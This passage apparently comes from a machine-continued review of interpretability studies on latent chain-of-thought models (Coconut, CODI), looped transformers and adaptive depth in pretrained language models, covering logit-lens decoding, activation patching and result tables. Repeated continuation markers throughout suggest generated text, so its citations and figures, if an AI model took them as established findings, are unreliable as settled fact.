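e_(k+1) = g(h_k)

where F is the whole transformer and g either leaves the state unchanged or applies a learned map. Each h is a latent thought, and each e is the input vector that g makes from the thought before it. After a fixed number of thoughts, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

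*The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that latent thoughts are attractive because a vector isn't limited to one word and could represent several possible next steps at once. Unlike a pass through a looped model, each latent thought takes up a new token position, and later positions can attend to earlier thoughts.

Two training methods recur in this research. Coconut starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces it with latent thoughts. CODI trains one model to answer using either written reasoning or latent thoughts, and pushes the model's hidden state before the answer to be similar in both cases, with the written case as the target.

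Researchers had read Coconut's thoughts as a search through a graph, because early thoughts gave probability to several candidate nodes and later ones concentrated on the nodes that lead to the target. Aswal and colleagues trained a control based on the same small GPT-2, with fixed learned vectors in place of the thoughts, so that nothing fed back. The control showed the same pattern. They also removed the thoughts at test time:

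| Model | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed vectors | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, the thoughts contained a readable search pattern that the models didn't need. A backup route could have compensated when the thoughts were removed, but patching them in place also had no effect. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts at once restored much of the original behaviour in both Coconut and CODI.

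In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervened on the thoughts one step at a time in the same two kinds of model. Aswal and colleagues describe the effects of these interventions as uneven and non-local, which fits poorly with the idea that each thought simply passes its result to the next.

### CODI on polynomial iteration

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave CODI a task in which the intermediate values are again known. The model receives numbers x_1, x_2 and so on, and has to compute

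s_1 = x_1

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first hop gives 6 · 9 + 1 = 55, which becomes 5. The second gives 5 · 4 + 1 = 21, which is the answer. Their standard model had three layers and six latent thoughts.

On two-hop questions, the logit lens decoded the intermediate value s_2 at all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. The last input, x_3, was not decodable at those positions. Attention carried it directly from the question to the answer position, where the model combined it with s_2.

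Liang and Pan then took pairs of questions with the same last input but different values of s_2, and replaced one question's state with the other's at a single position:

| Position of the replacement | Answers that changed to the other question's answer |
|---|---|
| Marker before the first thought | 90.1% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% |
| Thought 6 | 0% |

So s_2 is decodable at the last two thoughts, but replacing it there makes almost no difference. The model can still use the late copies, though. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read from only one thought, the model kept 97% of its accuracy with thought 2, 47% with thought 5 and 28% with thought 6. The answer position probably relies on the earlier copies when they are available, and a late replacement leaves those intact.

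With three hops, most of the trained models did work through the steps in order. The lens decoded s_2 from the early thoughts and s_3 from those near the end. When Liang and Pan corrupted x_1 or x_2, which determine s_2, restoring the original state helped mainly at the early thoughts. When they corrupted x_3, it helped most at the marker after the last thought. In some models, though, only s_3 was decodable.

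With four or more hops, the lens and the probes found only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two. This was still true with 31 hops, and allowing up to 20 thoughts did not reliably produce a longer chain. Restoring earlier inputs still helped at some thoughts, so these thoughts contained some information about the start of the chain, though not as decodable intermediate values.

The arithmetic allows a shortcut. If an input is 10, previous values of 3, 8 and 13 all give 30 after multiplication, so the differences between them no longer matter. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge values in this way because they share a factor with 50. The answer therefore often depends mostly on the last few inputs. A prime modulus has no such inputs, and there CODI did badly:

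| Modulus | Inputs that merge values | Written reasoning | CODI | No reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | None | 100% | 9% | 5% |
| 47 (prime) | None | 91% | 8% | 2% |
| 49 | 6 of 48 | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| 50 | 29 of 49 | 100% | 44% | 26% |
| 48 | 31 of 47 | 100% | 91% | 46% |

With modulus 41, the probes could no longer decode even the last intermediate value. Liang and Pan found the same split when they replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables, only some of which merge values. This supports their explanation that CODI compresses a long chain when the task can be solved without keeping the beginning. They probed only questions that the model answered correctly, which probably favours questions where the shortcut works.

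On five-hop questions, a three-layer transformer showed the full series of intermediate values at its input positions even without latent thoughts, but a five-layer version showed almost none of it.

### Family relations and adaptive depth

The models discussed so far had learned little except their task. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary pretrained language models use more layers when a problem has more steps. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

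The problems were short family stories. In a two-hop story, for example, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Stories ranged from two to ten hops, and the model had to answer in a single token, without writing out its reasoning.

The team applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer. For the causal test, they changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then restored the original state at one position and layer and measured how far the model returned to its original answer. Restoring the state at the changed word works in layers before the information has moved to other positions, while restoring it at the last token works in layers after the information has arrived there.

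In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the lens decoded correct answers to short stories several layers earlier than answers to long ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths. Patching showed that information generally left the changed word earlier in longer stories. In longer stories with only sibling relations, it also began to reach the last token earlier, but not in those with more varied relations.

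Earlier studies of depth efficiency had found no such adaptation, perhaps because they averaged over many tokens and measured difficulty less precisely.

Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA to train small additions to the attention weights.

| | Pretrained | LoRA | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
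| Lens finds answers to long stories later | In some larger models | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Patching shows more layers in use for long stories | Generally | Yes | Yes, over more of the network |
| Accuracy on stories longer than in training | Not tested | Stays high | Falls |
| General language ability | Intact | Mostly kept | Lost |

The lens and patching give different results for the LoRA models. A model can use more layers to move information between words and still make its answer readable at the same layer. The lens's results also depend on the coordinates in which a model represents information, so full fine-tuning may make family words readable earlier without making the computation faster.

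Phi-4-Reasoning had the largest gap between the lens and the final output. On ten-hop stories, its lens accuracy reached 50% in the middle layers but fell to 10% at the output, where the top token was often a blank line to be filled in. Curth and colleagues think this may be because their prompts didn't use the format the model was trained to expect.

### When decoded order matched causal order

These studies measure slightly different kinds of order. The permutation and CODI experiments test for each intermediate result, while the family-story experiments measure how much depth a longer chain takes.

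| Task | Order suggested by decoding | Result of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation walk in looped models | Nodes appear in hop order in most copies | The state controls the answer, but mixed walks mostly fail |
| CODI, three hops | s_2, then s_3 | Same order in most models |
| CODI, four or more hops | Only the last one or two values | Earlier inputs still have some effect |
| Family stories, all weights fine-tuned | Answers to longer stories appear later | The last relation reaches the final token first, and the first relation reaches it last |

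The clearest match is CODI with three hops, where restoring different inputs worked at different thoughts, in the expected order. The permutation result is less complete because replacing a whole state doesn't isolate the decoded node's effect.

In the family stories, the causal order conflicts with the order of the text. The fully fine-tuned models combine relations at intermediate words as they process the text, so information about the first relation may reach the last token only after passing through several of those words. A lens on the last token would not show these intermediate combinations.

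A probe can also find a correct intermediate result in a model that fails at the next step. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts and tested them on combinations of facts that didn't appear in training. The result of the first step could be decoded from an ordinary eight-layer transformer, but the model failed at the second. Kohli and colleagues suggest that training didn't push it to store the second fact in its deeper layers, where it was needed for the second step. A four-layer block run twice could use the same stored facts on both passes, and it eventually learned to do both steps.

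### From small models to large ones

The permutation models had at most about 26 million parameters and were trained only on permutation tasks. Each used a fixed number of passes, so it could fit its hops to that number. Huginn was trained on general text with a varying number of passes, which may be one reason lenses found so little order in its arithmetic. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that the staircase would form under conditions like Huginn's.

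Some evidence also comes from a larger looped model, Ouro 2.6B. Wu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned it on stories in which people pass a letter to one another, then trained a linear map to steer its later passes. On 256 questions about eight transfers, the model answered none correctly without steering and 251 with it. When they copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered run, it answered 248 correctly. The state entering a pass can therefore redirect attention in this larger model too, but only after training on this task. The result doesn't show that Ouro follows such steps when it answers ordinary questions.

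On the family stories, adaptive use of depth was clearest in the models that had lost their general language ability and weaker in those that kept it. A general model has to use the same layers for many other purposes, such as joining pieces of words. A large general model may therefore separate its steps less neatly than a small model trained on one task.

Scale doesn't rule out ordered steps, since Claude's intermediate results in arithmetic appeared in order and patching results were consistent with that order. But ordered steps in a small model show only that training can produce them, so each large model needs its own test. A lens's failures in small models are more useful as warnings about large ones. If a lens can miss steps that a small looped model takes, or find a search pattern that a small model doesn't use, researchers can't assume that it is reliable in a larger model whose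 steps they don't know.
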